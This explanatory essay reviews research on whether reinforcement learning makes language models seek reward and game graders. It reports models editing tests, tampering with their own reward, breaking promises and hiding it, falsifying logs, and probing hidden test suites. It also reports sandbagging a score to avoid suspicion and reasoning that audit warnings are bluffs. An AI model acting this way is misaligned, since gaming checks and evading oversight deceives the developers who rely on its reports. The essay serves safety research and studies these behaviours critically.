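Suppose $(s-l)T$ is 10 and $c$ is 0.1. If reward-seeking starts at one answer in a thousand, it needs about a thousand environments to win. If it starts at one in ten thousand, it needs about ten thousand environments.

Everything here depends on thoughts about graders transferring from one task to another, which the model assumes. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), a more formal theory in which training selects among reasoning strategies, also assumes that learning on one prompt helps on the others. Since both assume transfer, neither can be used to estimate how well it works.

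In Geodesic's one-task model, the behavior a policy learns can depend heavily on the starting point. In one simulation, honest work succeeds on 80% of problems and hacking always succeeds. If both start out equally common, the policy learns to hack. If hacking starts out rare, the policy learns honest work first, but switches to hacking with enough further training. When two motives earn the same reward, training makes the one that started out more common even more common. Geodesic presents these results as aids to intuition, not as evidence about language models.

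### Doubts about the model

*Physics of RL* warns against taking its details seriously. Real reasoning does not divide cleanly into reward-seeking and everything else, and effects from different tasks need not add up. The model also assumes that getting better at the task does not improve reward-seeking answers. The essay says this assumption is probably wrong and that correcting it would make reward-seeking win more easily. It proposes testing the equations by training small language models with known gaps between $s$ and $l$, measuring how much each skill transfers, and comparing the results with the predictions.

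One commenter on the essay wanted the model to account for the extra reasoning that reward-seeking requires. If reward-seeking is only useful on top of a local skill that the policy has to learn anyway, improving that skill without the extra reasoning may work better. The commenter also pointed out that other abilities, such as arithmetic, are useful across many tasks too. More varied training should therefore also favour ordinary general skills, which would raise $l$ on new tasks and narrow the gap.

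Another commenter asked which outcomes the essay was trying to tell apart. The author replied that the essay was meant to distinguish a policy whose actions happen to earn reward from one that thinks about the grading process in order to earn it. The second kind, a reward-seeker, could still behave well outside training, for instance if it reasoned about what a good grader would reward. The commenter objected that this distinction combines two separate questions, whether a policy plans ahead and whether it treats the grading process as something it can influence. A policy might plan carefully to satisfy a faulty reward function without considering whether to interfere with the grader.

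### Do refits add enough variety?

*Physics of RL* does not discuss refits, so this is an inference from its model. Ten refits give a policy ten versions of one reward model, mostly on similar prompts. They look like a small addition to the variety in training, since a developer may already use thousands of environments with different tasks, tools and graders. Reward-seeking gains from variety only where it transfers better than local skills do. Local skills transfer very well between versions of the same grader, because most of what worked under one version still works under the next.

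Refits could have a larger effect by reopening the gap between $s$ and $l$. When a refit makes padding unprofitable, $l$ falls for a policy that relied on padding. If reward-seeking answers keep their reward, the gap reopens and $p$ has more time to grow. In the rough calculation, ten refits that each reopened the same gap for the same length of time would help reward-seeking about as much as having ten times as many environments.

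But reward-seeking answers keep their reward only if the policy can tell what the new grader rewards. The essay says that reward-seeking is always rewarded, but adds in a footnote that this assumes the policy can infer the reward function well enough. Just after a hidden reward model is refit, the policy may still believe that long answers score well. In that case $s$ falls together with $l$, and no gap opens between them unless training corrects the belief faster than it corrects an ordinary habit. On this reasoning, a series of hidden reward models should encourage reward-seeking much less than a series of rubrics or test suites that the policy can read.

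### Turner's objection

Alex Turner's doubts apply even when the policy can see exactly what earns reward. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), he argues that reward is better thought of as a chisel that shapes the agent's computations than as the agent's goal. When an agent gets a reward for putting rubbish in a bin, training strengthens the computations that led it to do so, such as recognising rubbish and picking it up. If the agent was not thinking about reward at the time, training does not strengthen thoughts about reward.

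Turner disputes the usual reply that training selects for agents with high reward and so should produce agents that want reward. Turner argues that evolution selected for reproductive success without producing animals that pursue it as their main goal. Selecting for reward also selects for anything that always accompanies reward. If an agent gets reward only by reaching a red object, and there are no other red objects around, training favours going to red objects as strongly as it favours seeking reward.

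He gives another reason to expect that agents won't become reward-seekers. An agent that already cares about tidying rubbish could work out that pressing its own reward button would change what it cares about. It would then tidy less in future, so it has a reason not to press the button.

Refits are directly relevant to the red-object argument, though Turner does not discuss them. They break the link between reward and habits such as padding. But honest work and shared errors should still earn a good reward, so refits only partly weaken Turner's case against reward-seeking.

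Turner conceded in 2022 that training on a broad set of tasks might favour thoughts about reward, since every task could reinforce them, while habits specific to one task would be reinforced only in that task. *Physics of RL* describes much the same mechanism. He added that such training selects just as strongly for agents that simply do the rewarded activities, and acknowledged that he had not worked out how starting from a pretrained language model would affect this.

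One critic of the essay accepted that trained policies probably do not purely optimise anything. But the critic doubted that they depart from reward maximisation in the particular ways Turner described, since researchers use gradient descent to find policies that get a lot of reward.

The networks trained by Duan and colleagues and by Wang and colleagues learned to treat past rewards as evidence and to choose actions that earned more. So the kind of training Turner discusses can produce a policy that actively searches for reward. However, those networks received reward as an explicit input, and a bandit problem has no task other than earning reward.

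In 2025 Turner restated his position in response to people who thought that reward hacking by language models had refuted it. He thinks nearly all the known cases involve a model finding an unintended solution, such as hard-coding the answers to tests, rather than trying to maximise the reward signal itself. But he now considers reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022, partly because language models already understand the concept of reward when reinforcement learning begins. Thoughts about reward can therefore occur early enough for training to strengthen them. He still predicts that a model will not spontaneously become a reward optimiser.

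One reader replied that recent models seem to want, in a weak sense, to solve the task, but that their idea of solving it is closer to what earns reward than to what people intend. If the trend continues, this reader expects reinforcement learning to turn capable models at least partly into fitness-seekers. Another reader doubted that there is a natural distinction between finding an unintended solution and tampering with the reward. A model told to minimise a program's running time had overwritten the timer so that it always returned zero, which looks like both.

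Turner's argument counts more against policies that value reward for its own sake than against policies that game graders in general. A policy that looks for whatever will pass each new set of tests is gaming graders in general, even if it would never tamper with its own reward signal.

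## Do trained models follow what they believe the grader rewards?

If training mostly produces habits, as Turner thinks, a model should behave the same whatever it believes about its grader, whereas a reward-seeking model should change its behaviour when that belief changes.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) at Apollo Research and OpenAI, in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, built an experiment that measures reward-seeking by how strongly a model's behaviour responds to its beliefs about the grader's preferences.

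The simplest way to change such a belief would be to state the grader's preference in the prompt, but capable models often distrust such statements. In one trial, a model thought the stated preference was a trap and followed OpenAI's leadership instead. In another, a model followed the user's preference because it reasoned that graders would reward that. A test that only counted choices would have recorded this reward-seeking model as loyal to the user.

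Reading a model's written reasoning also has problems, because a model can act on a belief without writing it down, and what it writes often does not lead clearly to its final action.

### Two copies with opposite beliefs

Højmark and colleagues therefore changed the belief through training. In synthetic document fine-tuning, researchers use a language model to write thousands of news articles, textbooks, memos and other documents that all take a false claim for granted. They then train the model under study on these documents, the same way developers train models on web pages. Afterwards, the model tends to treat the claim as fact.

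Most of the claims concerned Python style. A programmer can build a list with a one-line "comprehension" or a longer for-loop, and both work equally well. The researchers trained one copy of a model on documents in which OpenAI's code grader rewards comprehensions, mixed with documents in which users prefer loops. A second copy got the reverse. Each copy's training data included about 4,600 documents, or 10 million tokens, on the grader's preference and about the same amount on users' preferences. None of the documents was meant to show a model acting on these preferences, because the copies could then have imitated that behavior.

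The measure is the difference between the two copies:

$$\text{gap} = R(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - R(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$$

Here $f$ is a feature such as using comprehensions, $\neg f$ is its opposite, $G$ is the grader, and $D$ is the opposing authority. $R(G_f, D_{\neg f})$ is how often the model's code shows $f$ when the model believes that $G$ prefers $f$ and $D$ prefers $\neg f$. If the first copy uses comprehensions in 90% of its programs and the second in 40%, the gap is 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model that followed the users would have a negative gap, and a model that used comprehensions equally often regardless of who preferred them would have a gap of zero.

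Testing a single copy of the model could not show whether it follows what it believes the grader rewards. If that copy used comprehensions 90% of the time, the model might have preferred them all along, or the documents might just have reminded it of them.

The opposing authority solves a different problem, which the researchers call belief transfer. A model that learns only that the grader likes comprehensions may infer that users like them too, and write them for the users' sake. Early experiments with one authority at a time failed for this reason. In one, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership was given documents in which a fictional European law favoured comprehensions. The model concluded that the leadership must endorse the law, so it started using comprehensions.

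A gap in percentage points has a ceiling, since a model that already uses comprehensions 95% of the time can hardly use them more. For results averaged over several features, the researchers use the gap in log-odds instead:

$$\Delta_f = \log\frac{R_1}{1-R_1} - \log\frac{R_2}{1-R_2}$$

where $R_1$ and $R_2$ are the two rates in the previous formula. An increase of 0.69 means that the odds have doubled, whatever the starting rate.

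### Checking the method on models with known aims

A gap in the grader's favour is weak evidence if the method finds one in every model. To check whether it does, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, a model whose weights OpenAI has published: one to please users, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership.

To make each version, the researchers told the original model to act for that version's authority in tasks where the three authorities disagreed, and kept the attempts in which it did. They then had the model rewrite its reasoning so that pleasing the authority appeared to be its own goal instead of an instruction, and trained it on the results.

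On short Python problems, the method identified the right authority for all three versions. For example, the version that pleased the grader had a gap of 81 points in the grader's favour when users wanted the opposite. On three other sets of coding tasks, the method still worked for the grader and leadership versions, but the version that was supposed to please users leaned slightly towards the grader on all three sets.

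The researchers attribute the result more to this version of the model than to the method. The original model already favoured the grader, and the attempt to make it favour users was the least successful of the three, though this version had moved towards users compared with the original. The explanation is reasonable, but it makes the size of the gap in any one model harder to interpret. Documents about the grader might also be more convincing than those about users, which would inflate the grader's gap. A change in the gap between two versions of the same model is better evidence, because both are given the same documents.

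### Models that had learned to cheat on tests

Redwood Research supplied two models it had trained with reinforcement learning on coding tasks. One started from gpt-oss-120b and the other from Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from another developer. The reward depended on unit tests, small programs that check whether code works. Both models learned to edit the test files instead of solving the problems.

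Højmark and colleagues applied their method to each model before and after this training. The table shows the average gap in the grader's favour on short Python problems, for comprehensions against loops:

| Model | Before training to cheat | After |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 33 points | 86 points |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2 points | 15 points |

The difference between the two models fits with Redwood's report that gpt-oss-120b learned to seek reward faster and wrote about it more openly. Most of the other coding tasks also showed larger gaps after training, though the results for Kimi were unclear in one set.

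The documents never mentioned the tests these models had learned to edit, so learning only to edit tests would not explain why a model responds to whether a grader rewards comprehensions. At least in gpt-oss-120b, practice at exploiting one kind of grader seems to have made the model more responsive to graders in general. This is a form of the transfer that *Physics of RL* had to assume. It falls short of general gaming, because using a comprehension to earn reward doesn't exploit the grader, and the documents had stated what the grader rewards.

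### How o3 changed during training

Developers do not normally train models to cheat on purpose, so the researchers also studied a real training run. OpenAI gave them four checkpoints, or saved versions, of o3, a reasoning model it released in 2025. All four came from a stage of reinforcement learning meant to make the model more capable, before any safety training.

The researchers trained 36 copies of every checkpoint, one for each combination of three coding-style features, six pairs of authorities and both directions of preference. They tested the copies on 14 sets of coding tasks. On average, the gap in the grader's favour grew between the early and late checkpoints, whichever authority opposed the grader. The gap between two other authorities, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, changed comparatively little.

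This comparison helps rule out the explanation that the later checkpoints were just better at absorbing documents, which should have made them more responsive to every authority. The researchers checked several other explanations, including longer reasoning, and none adequately accounted for the rise. The rise was clear on short Python problems and on a task about promises, but results were mixed on ordinary programming exercises and on coding tasks that involved an ethical dilemma.

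The task about promises also tested honesty. The model has to finish a coding job using an editing tool, but to get the access it needs, it must first promise a supervisor that it will never use that tool. It can then keep the promise and fail, or break it and finish. For this test, one copy learned from the documents that the grader rewards completing the task and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other learned the reverse.

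| Checkpoint | Promises broken if the grader rewards completion | Promises broken if the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The belief that the grader rewards completion roughly doubled the odds of a broken promise in the early checkpoint and multiplied them by nearly 70 in the late one. The researchers found the same pattern in a second task, Log Falsification, where the model faces bad consequences unless it falsifies a regulatory report.

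In one transcript from the late checkpoint, the model recalled that the leadership treats any broken commitment as a failure. It then reasoned that the grader would run unit tests, which would fail unless the model finished the job. It made a promise, broke it by using the tool and did not tell the user.

The late checkpoint already broke its promise about 87% of the time before it had read any of the documents, so the belief that the grader rewards completion did not make an honest model dishonest. The opposite belief had a larger effect, making the model keep its promises even though the leadership now wanted the task done. Developers who saw the rate fall from 87% to 9% after correcting a grader might well think they had repaired the model, but here a belief about the reward produced the same fall.

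### Limits of the experiment

Højmark and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence of growth comes from one training run of one model family. The tasks are also mostly short and simple, unlike the long projects where reward-seeking would matter most. Because the method compares only a few authorities, it could miss one that influences the model more than the grader does, such as OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave.

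The method was also hard to get working. The researchers revised the documents and the training recipe many times, and a model could often repeat a claim when asked but fail to use it in a task. If another model showed no gap, the documents might simply not have had enough effect. More capable models might also detect that someone had altered their beliefs.

Most of the reported rates come from a single fine-tuning run. When the team repeated one setting five times on a smaller model, the final rates ranged from 82% to 86%. The true variation is probably larger, because the training documents overlapped heavily between the repeats, but it would have to be many times larger to explain the late checkpoint's 78-point gap.

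### Reasoning about oversight

The contrastive experiments measure what a model does. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, a post on OpenAI's alignment blog, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) studied what o3 wrote in its reasoning during the same stage of training. The term "metagaming" comes from tabletop games, where it means using knowledge from outside the game to choose a move within it. In the post, a model metagames when it reasons about feedback or oversight outside the scenario its task describes.

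For example, a model that was told not to use code for its calculations considered using it anyway. It reasoned that someone could inspect the conversation and see the code, so it obeyed. Its answer looks the same as one from a model that simply follows instructions, but it might have used code if it had thought nobody could check.

Metagaming is broader than suspecting a test. A model can metagame without deciding whether it is in training, in an evaluation or talking to a real user, and even when it is wrong about how it will be judged. Metagaming also differs from reward-seeking, because a model may think about its grader and then ignore it, or follow the grader's preferences without reasoning about anything outside the task.

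Schoen and Nitishinskaya found that metagaming increased during training, on both alignment evaluations and difficult engineering tasks. In the alignment evaluations, the share of answers in which the model wrote that it might be in an alignment evaluation rose from 2% to 20.6%, although this stage of training included no alignment tasks. On the engineering tasks, that share stayed at zero. The model did not get much better at telling real conversations from evaluations when asked afterwards, so it seems to have become more inclined to mention evaluations rather than better at recognising them.

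Longer reasoning does not explain the increase either. On Log Falsification, metagaming rose steadily while the length of the reasoning barely changed. In another task, the model learned that a high score would block its release, which gave it an incentive to do badly on purpose. Reasoning about being evaluated increased over training in this task, but not in a version where a low score would block release.

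The model also acted on its guesses, and later checkpoints searched their surroundings for a grader more often. They increasingly used words like "watchers" and "scoreboard" to refer to whoever might be judging the answer. The researchers found these terms only through extensive manual reading, so a search for words like "reward" would have missed some of the metagaming.

Over the same period, successful reward hacking remained very rare across all the training environments, so a long series of exploits and corrections probably did not cause the growth in metagaming. Thinking about the grader can also increase reward without any cheating. A model that works out what the hidden tests will check can write code that passes them, and most of the time that code will also be correct. Redwood's results show that rewarding exploits can greatly increase reward-seeking, but the o3 results suggest that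 successful exploits may not be necessary.

The rate of misaligned behaviour did not follow metagaming in any simple way. In a task where the model could lie to a safety board about its own survey answers, the model reasoned about oversight more and more during this stage, but it lied roughly as often at the end as at the start. Schoen and Nitishinskaya also looked for the openly malicious persona that some models develop after researchers train them on bad behaviour, and found no sign of it.

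### What changed by the time of release

After this stage, o3 went through further training, including safety training. OpenAI's figures for three tasks show very different outcomes:

| Task | Metagaming at the late checkpoint | Metagaming in the released model |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting on a coding task that is impossible | 62.1% | 58.3% |
| Log Falsification | 54.9% | 2.7% |
| Answering questions when a high score blocks release | 23.5% | 54.5% |

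In Log Falsification, misaligned actions also fell, from 95.2% to 0.7%. The misalignment may have been repaired, or the model may have learned to keep its thoughts about oversight out of its written reasoning. The researchers were still working on a way to tell which had happened. On the questions where a high score blocked release, misaligned actions rose from 1.7% to 10.8%, despite safety training in between.

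Schoen and Nitishinskaya suggest a reason safety training might not remove metagaming. When a model gives the wrong answer in a safety exercise, training may more easily change its belief about what the exercise rewards than get it to start reasoning from the developers' principles. This explanation applies the belief-change version of the refit argument to safety training, but the three tasks do not establish it.

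Metagaming seems to be much rarer in ordinary use. Reviewers confirmed it in about 0.01% of sampled internal conversations with OpenAI's coding agent and in about 0.03% of the model's turns in sampled ChatGPT traffic. The samples came from different models, so their rates aren't comparable with each other or with those in the table.

### The odd-number test

Alignment evaluations often use complicated stories, which makes it hard to tell what a model is responding to. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* describes a much simpler test. The model gets a direct instruction about what number to produce and a hint that an odd number would earn a reward. The "gaming rate" is how often the model follows the hint.

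The late o3 checkpoint followed the hint more often than both the early checkpoint and the released model, even when the researchers reworded the instructions. It also responded to the hint's meaning, as training made it more likely to follow a hint labelled "score" or "grade", but it did not follow one labelled "cost" or "loss". When the researchers wrote the hint in a programming language designed to be almost unreadable, the late checkpoint decoded it through reasoning alone and followed it.

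To test whether the model had misunderstood what they wanted, the researchers told it that following the hint would be misaligned and that they did not want it to do so. The late checkpoint still followed the hint some of the time. A warning that most answers would be audited had a limited effect. Even when the prompt stated that a person would read the reasoning behind any answer that broke the instructions, the gaming rate did not fall to zero. In some of these cases, the model reasoned its way to the conclusion that the threat was a bluff.

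Højmark and colleagues give an example from a similar test in which the user asked for a random odd number. A stray block of data showed a grader that rewarded even numbers, and the model answered 4.

These tests show that the late checkpoint gave great weight to an apparent reward, but they do not settle why. One reader of *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* thought such an obvious hack would be a bad idea for a schemer because the hack would expose it. The author replied that the model had little reason to expect serious consequences from being caught in a toy exercise, and that its reasoning was too convoluted to classify. The setup also differed from ordinary RLHF because the prompt described the supposed reward.

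### Are these transcripts evidence of anything wrong?

One critic argued in a 2026 essay that the concept of metagaming is confused. A language model receives only text and has to work out what the writer wanted. If someone sets a task that they obviously intend to mark, thinking about how they will mark it is part of understanding the task. Someone else might write almost the same prompt and not want the model to consider the marking. The model cannot tell which of these the writer wants without thinking about who wrote the prompt and why, and that thinking may itself count as metagaming.

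The critic's main example is a transcript that Schoen and Nitishinskaya published. In it, o3 has to decide whether a piece of text is part of a process by which developers oversee its behaviour. The model speculates at length about who wrote the question and tries to remember which dataset it came from. The critic also found the question ambiguous, and resolved it by looking up the dataset's paper. If a careful human reader also turns to the question's source to interpret it, the transcript is poor evidence of a strange disposition in the model.

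A co-author replied that they chose this transcript to show how tangled the reasoning could become, and admitted that the post should have explained this. Other transcripts were clearer, such as those containing worries about a monitor not mentioned in the task. The co-author also pointed out that the post does not describe metagaming as harmful in itself.

The criticism casts more doubt on the percentages than on the trend. The amount of metagaming a judge model counts depends on where it draws the line between the task and its surroundings, but if it draws the same line for every checkpoint, it should still detect an increase. The contrastive experiments do not depend on that line, because they count comprehensions and broken promises without interpreting any transcript. The critic accepts that these experiments show models adapting to what they think the grader rewards.

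The critic also thinks that models pursue reward flexibly mainly in situations that look like graded exercises. In everyday use, the critic mostly sees reinforcement learning produce something more like reflexes, which don't adapt to new evidence. For example, Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model, has verbal mannerisms that the critic suspects a simple judge rewarded in training. It can explain exactly why a particular user dislikes them and then carry on using them. The co-author disagreed, citing other users who regularly see models cheat on ordinary coding work.

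Both may be partly right. Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as a property a model has in certain situations, and they expect to find it most in coding, where developers apply the most reinforcement learning. In the behavioral selection model, a reflex that persists despite clear evidence against it is a kludge. A model could have many such reflexes in conversation and still closely follow what it believes the grader rewards when it sees a test suite.

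### Grader awareness in newer models

The model in the two o3 studies is now several generations old, but developers and outside testers have reported related behaviour in newer models. Højmark and colleagues collect several examples from 2026, mostly from system cards, the reports that developers publish alongside their models.

According to Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.8, early snapshots of the model speculated about what a grader would probably check and adjusted their answers to suit. Anthropic also used a monitor that reads the model's internal activations instead of its words. In about 5% of sampled training episodes, the monitor found signs that the model was aware of a grader. These signs appeared even where the prompt did not mention grading and the model wrote nothing about it. If the monitor is right, counts based on written reasoning will miss part of the behaviour.

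The card for Claude Mythos Preview describes a model that gained access to the correct answers without permission, then submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". The model gave up some of its score to avoid attention, so a habit of maximising the score doesn't fully explain what it did. A grader that looked only at the result would have had little reason to flag the solution.

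The evidence for Claude Fable 5 comes closest to showing a cause. Anthropic trained simple classifiers on the model's activations and found that the model represented environments differently depending on how easily it could exploit them. This distinction and the model's unwritten reasoning about graders both grew over training. When Anthropic pushed the activations away from the representation of the grader, the model's behaviour changed and its training reward fell. At least some of its reward therefore depended on representing the grader, which would be unnecessary if the model were only following habits.

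METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, detected more cheating from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than from any other public model it had tested with the same software. METR reported that the model put exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal information about a hidden test suite. So hiding a grader may not be enough to prevent gaming if a coding agent can submit several attempts.

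A model can notice a grader and still do the task properly, so being aware of a grader is not the same as seeking reward. The Fable 5 result goes beyond awareness, but Anthropic did not test whether the model would follow the grader against its developers' wishes. The contrastive experiments did test this.

### A model taught to exploit reward models

An earlier experiment comes closer to testing whether gaming extends to new flaws. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic also used synthetic documents to give a model beliefs about graders, in this case about supposed biases in reward models. After they trained the model to exploit some of these biases, it also exploited others that it had encountered only in the documents.

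The model must have connected what it had read about reward models with a general tendency to produce whatever they score highly, because separate habits would not explain its behaviour on biases it had not practised exploiting. Refitting the reward model to remove one bias would leave that tendency intact.

But Marks and colleagues installed this tendency on purpose, to test whether auditors would find a model's hidden objective. They gave the model information about the biases and trained it to exploit them. A policy in ordinary RLHF gets no such information. The experiment therefore shows that a language model can have a general disposition to exploit reward models, but not how likely ordinary training is to produce one.

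None of these studies varied the number of refits. Højmark and colleagues compared models before and after training, Schoen and Nitishinskaya followed one training run, and Marks and colleagues built the disposition into a model directly. Their results make it more plausible that models can game graders in general and that the tendencies behind this can grow during training. To test whether refitting contributes to that growth, researchers would have to compare policies given the same amount of training but different numbers of graders.

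## Does correcting one exploit reduce the others?

A refit corrects the exploits that developers have noticed. Suppose a policy both pads its answers and flatters users, and a refit penalises only the padding. If these are separate habits, the flattery should stay as it was. If both come from a single aim to score well, the flattery should fall only if the refit weakens that aim, rather than just teaching the policy that padding no longer scores well.

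If correcting one exploit also makes an uncorrected one less common, that is a sign that the correction weakened a general aim of gaming graders. If the uncorrected exploit stays as common as before, the result is harder to interpret, because the exploits could be separate habits or the policy's general aim could be intact.

### A model that went from flattery to editing its own reward

Anthropic's *Sycophancy to subterfuge* (2024) describes an early experiment of this kind by Carson Denison and colleagues. They trained a language model on a series of tasks that each rewarded some form of cheating. In the earliest tasks, the model earned reward by echoing the user's political views. In later ones, it could alter a checklist so that unfinished work looked complete. Finally, the researchers gave the model a task they never trained it on, in which it could edit a version of its own code to raise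 its reward.

The model edited its reward in 45 of 32,768 trials, or about 0.14%, and hid the edit in seven of them. A model trained only to be helpful never edited its reward in 100,000 trials, where the same rate would have produced about 137 cases. Practice at milder cheating therefore led, though very rarely, to a kind of cheating the model had not practised.

The researchers then trained the model against sycophancy, one of the exploits it had learned. Afterwards it edited its reward much less often, but still more often than the model that had never seen the cheating tasks. Training with a preference model that favoured helpful, honest and harmless answers made no significant difference.

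The correction for flattery seems to have partly carried over to reward editing, through whatever connected the two. This is consistent with either a partial repair or a general strategy that survived in a weaker form. The set-up was artificial, since the researchers told the model that it was in training and gave it a hidden scratchpad for planning. The rates are therefore little evidence of how often an ordinary model would tamper with its reward.

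### From coding exploits to broader misbehaviour

Exploiting a grader can also affect behaviour unrelated to graders. In 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues found that models trained on exploitable coding tasks went on to sabotage safety research and reason about harmful goals. Researchers call this "emergent misalignment", in which narrow training produces bad behaviour across many situations. Jose and Stastny repeated the experiment in *Shallow Beliefs* (2026).

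Jose and Stastny trained the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 on 103 coding problems whose tests they deliberately made wrong. The system prompt hinted at exploits, such as ending the program before any test could run. They then looked for other misbehaviour. In one scenario, the model could use blackmail to stop its company from installing a monitoring system. In another, it could frame a colleague for breaking financial rules.

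The models came to cheat on nearly every problem, and their other misbehaviour rose as the cheating spread. Jose and Stastny compared two ways to prevent the rise in other misbehaviour. Removing the exploits from the training tasks kept it low. Inoculation prompting meant telling the models in the prompt that cheating was acceptable in this setting. These models still learned to cheat, but otherwise behaved about as well as models that had never learned to.

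So practice at exploiting a grader doesn't necessarily make a model worse elsewhere. The effect seems to depend on how the model interprets the exploit. However, Jose and Stastny mention another replication, on different models, that found no measurable benefit from the prompt.

Both measures were in place from the start of training, whereas a refit comes after the policy has learned the exploit, so it may work less well. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, the deception and concealment that can develop from reward hacking may survive later safety training. After OpenAI's o3 went through safety training, misaligned actions almost disappeared from one task but became more common in another.

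Jose and Stastny tested a different kind of early correction in their main experiment. Before the coding tasks, they trained a model on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find flaws. The model adopted this view in conversation and defended it in debates. Yet after it learned to cheat, it misbehaved more than models not trained on the documents, with misalignment scores of 0.37 to 0.55 across training runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the others.

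The documents had already made the model somewhat worse on the blackmail scenario before it learned to cheat, but the difference remained when the researchers excluded that scenario. A model can therefore express the belief its developers wanted but later act on a different one. Developers who ask a policy about an exploit after a refit could be misled in the same way.

### Gaming spread most where corrections spread least

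Beigi and colleagues measured how far both exploits and corrections spread among sycophancy, answer length and coding. They first trained a "hacker" to exploit a reward model in one area and tested it in the others. Training on code gaming alone raised the rate of sycophancy from 36.2% to 58.7%, and training on sycophancy raised the rate of code gaming from 4.2% to 28.3%.

These increases are measured against the model before reinforcement learning. A better comparison would be a model trained for just as long on coding tasks that it could not exploit, because reinforcement learning alone may make a model more sycophantic.

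To correct the exploits, Beigi and colleagues trained an "auditor", a small network that reads the reward model's internal activations and estimates whether a high-scoring answer is genuine. While a policy trains, the auditor cuts the reward for suspicious answers. They trained one auditor in each area and used it in all three:

| Auditor trained on | Sycophancy rate | Answer length | Code gaming rate |
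|---|---|---|---|
| No auditor | 72.4% | 347 tokens | 61.3% |
| Sycophancy | 38.4% | 178 tokens | 48.2% |
| Answer length | 42.1% | 162 tokens | 51.6% |
| Code gaming | 54.8% | 246 tokens | 19.6% |
| All three | 39.2% | 165 tokens | 21.4% |

The sycophancy auditor shortened answers about 90% as much as the auditor trained on length, but it reduced code gaming only about 30% as much as the coding auditor. Developers who correct padding and flattery may therefore leave most code gaming in place, and code gaming was the exploit that spread most strongly to other areas.

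The table is better evidence about graders than about policies. An auditor acts while a policy trains, so a good result in a new area means that the auditor recognised exploits there, not that a policy corrected for flattery became less inclined to game its tests. The effect of a refit could spread in the same way if a reward model that learned to penalise padding also lowered its scores for other kinds of filler. By contrast, Denison and colleagues retrained the policy itself and then gave it a chance to tamper without further correction.

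### Penalties that carried over to new tasks

*Countdown-Code* (2026) provides a clearer case of a correction that changed the policy. The researchers trained models on tasks with a known exploit and subtracted a penalty from the reward whenever they detected cheating. They then tested a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on two other sets of coding problems. As they increased the penalty used in training, the rate of cheating fell from 38% to 15% on one set and from 14% to 3% on the other.

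The policy cheated less on problems outside its training, which is consistent with correcting one exploit reducing others. But the penalty applied throughout training, so it may have kept the policy from learning to cheat instead of removing a tendency it already had. The penalty also required a way to detect cheating, whereas ordinary refits depend on labellers, who may miss an exploit.

Prevention can also work across different prompts. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) reports on a model that learned to exploit its grader while its prompts described it as a programmer. Under that prompt, it cheated 49.8% of the time. Adding a term to the training objective cut cheating to almost zero under that prompt and three others. The paper's explanation is that the term made the model less likely to try the exploit during training, so reinforcement learning had fewer chances to strengthen it.

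### Closing loopholes one after another

A single correction and test reproduces only part of a series of refits. In several experiments from 2026, researchers made repeated corrections and recorded what replaced the exploits they had removed.

In Baldo and colleagues' counselling task, a language model looked for new bad habits in the policy's replies every five training steps and could add one penalty each time. It found 20 habits over 200 steps. The rarer ones disappeared soon after being penalised, while the most common ones persisted at low rates. By the end, the average reply showed fewer than two of the 20 habits, compared with more than four for a policy trained without penalties. The penalised policy also scored higher on a benchmark of counselling quality.

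The most informative habit is opening replies with "Okay". Without penalties, it spread from almost no replies to about 60%. With penalties, it spread in the same way until the language model added one that explicitly covered it, so any earlier penalties had not slowed it down. We would expect this if the habits were separate and each needed its own correction.

Blocking one exploit can even make another more common. Lyu and colleagues point out that their training method strengthens an exploit only if the judge accepts it more often than the policy's average answer. Suppose one exploit fools the judge 80% of the time and makes up nearly all the policy's answers. A second exploit that works 50% of the time is then below average, so training weakens it. If a refit blocks the first exploit and the average acceptance rate drops to 20%, the second is well above average and training strengthens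 it, even though the policy has learned nothing new about graders.

The same rule explains a failed prediction in one of the runs where Lyu and colleagues blocked the leading exploit. They expected a particular exploit to take over, but the judge accepted it only 30% of the time, barely more often than it accepted the policy's ordinary answers (26%), and a different exploit took over. In two other runs, blocking the exploit that the judge accepted most often did not change which exploit won, because the policy had been relying on a different one.

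Patching can also leave the grader with other flaws. *Recursive Reward Improvement via Adversarial Meta-Prompt Evolution* (2026) describes a system in which an adversary attacks a rubric, the system adds criteria to stop the attack, and the adversary tries again. After the first patch, the adversary found a new exploit in 247 of 293 cases (84%). The system then patched those too. The share of tasks on which the honest answer outscored the exploit rose from 0.1% before any patches to 33% afterwards.

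The rubrics had improved a great deal, but an honest policy would still have been at a disadvantage on most of these tasks. This supports the premise that a corrected grader usually has another exploitable flaw. However, a separate adversary searched for the flaws, so the result does not show what a policy would learn from encountering them one at a time.

Developers can apply a correction to more than one test environment. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (2026) describes a system that keeps a shared pool of fixes, so a flaw found in one environment need not be rediscovered in the next. The system's designers thought one round of patching was not enough because the exploits they found were varied and kept recurring.

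### A hundred rounds of new rules

The longest series of corrections comes from Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*. They turned regulations into 72 simulated environments, 32 of which used a real regulation without the amendments that had closed its loopholes. A 30-billion-parameter policy proposed strategies, and a language model simulated and scored the results.

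In one environment, the policy earned points for flying to its destination cheaply. It found "hidden-city" ticketing, in which a traveller books a cheaper flight with a layover in the city they want and gets off there. Whenever the policy exploited a loophole, the researchers added a rule against it to the prompt, and later strategies that broke the rule earned nothing.

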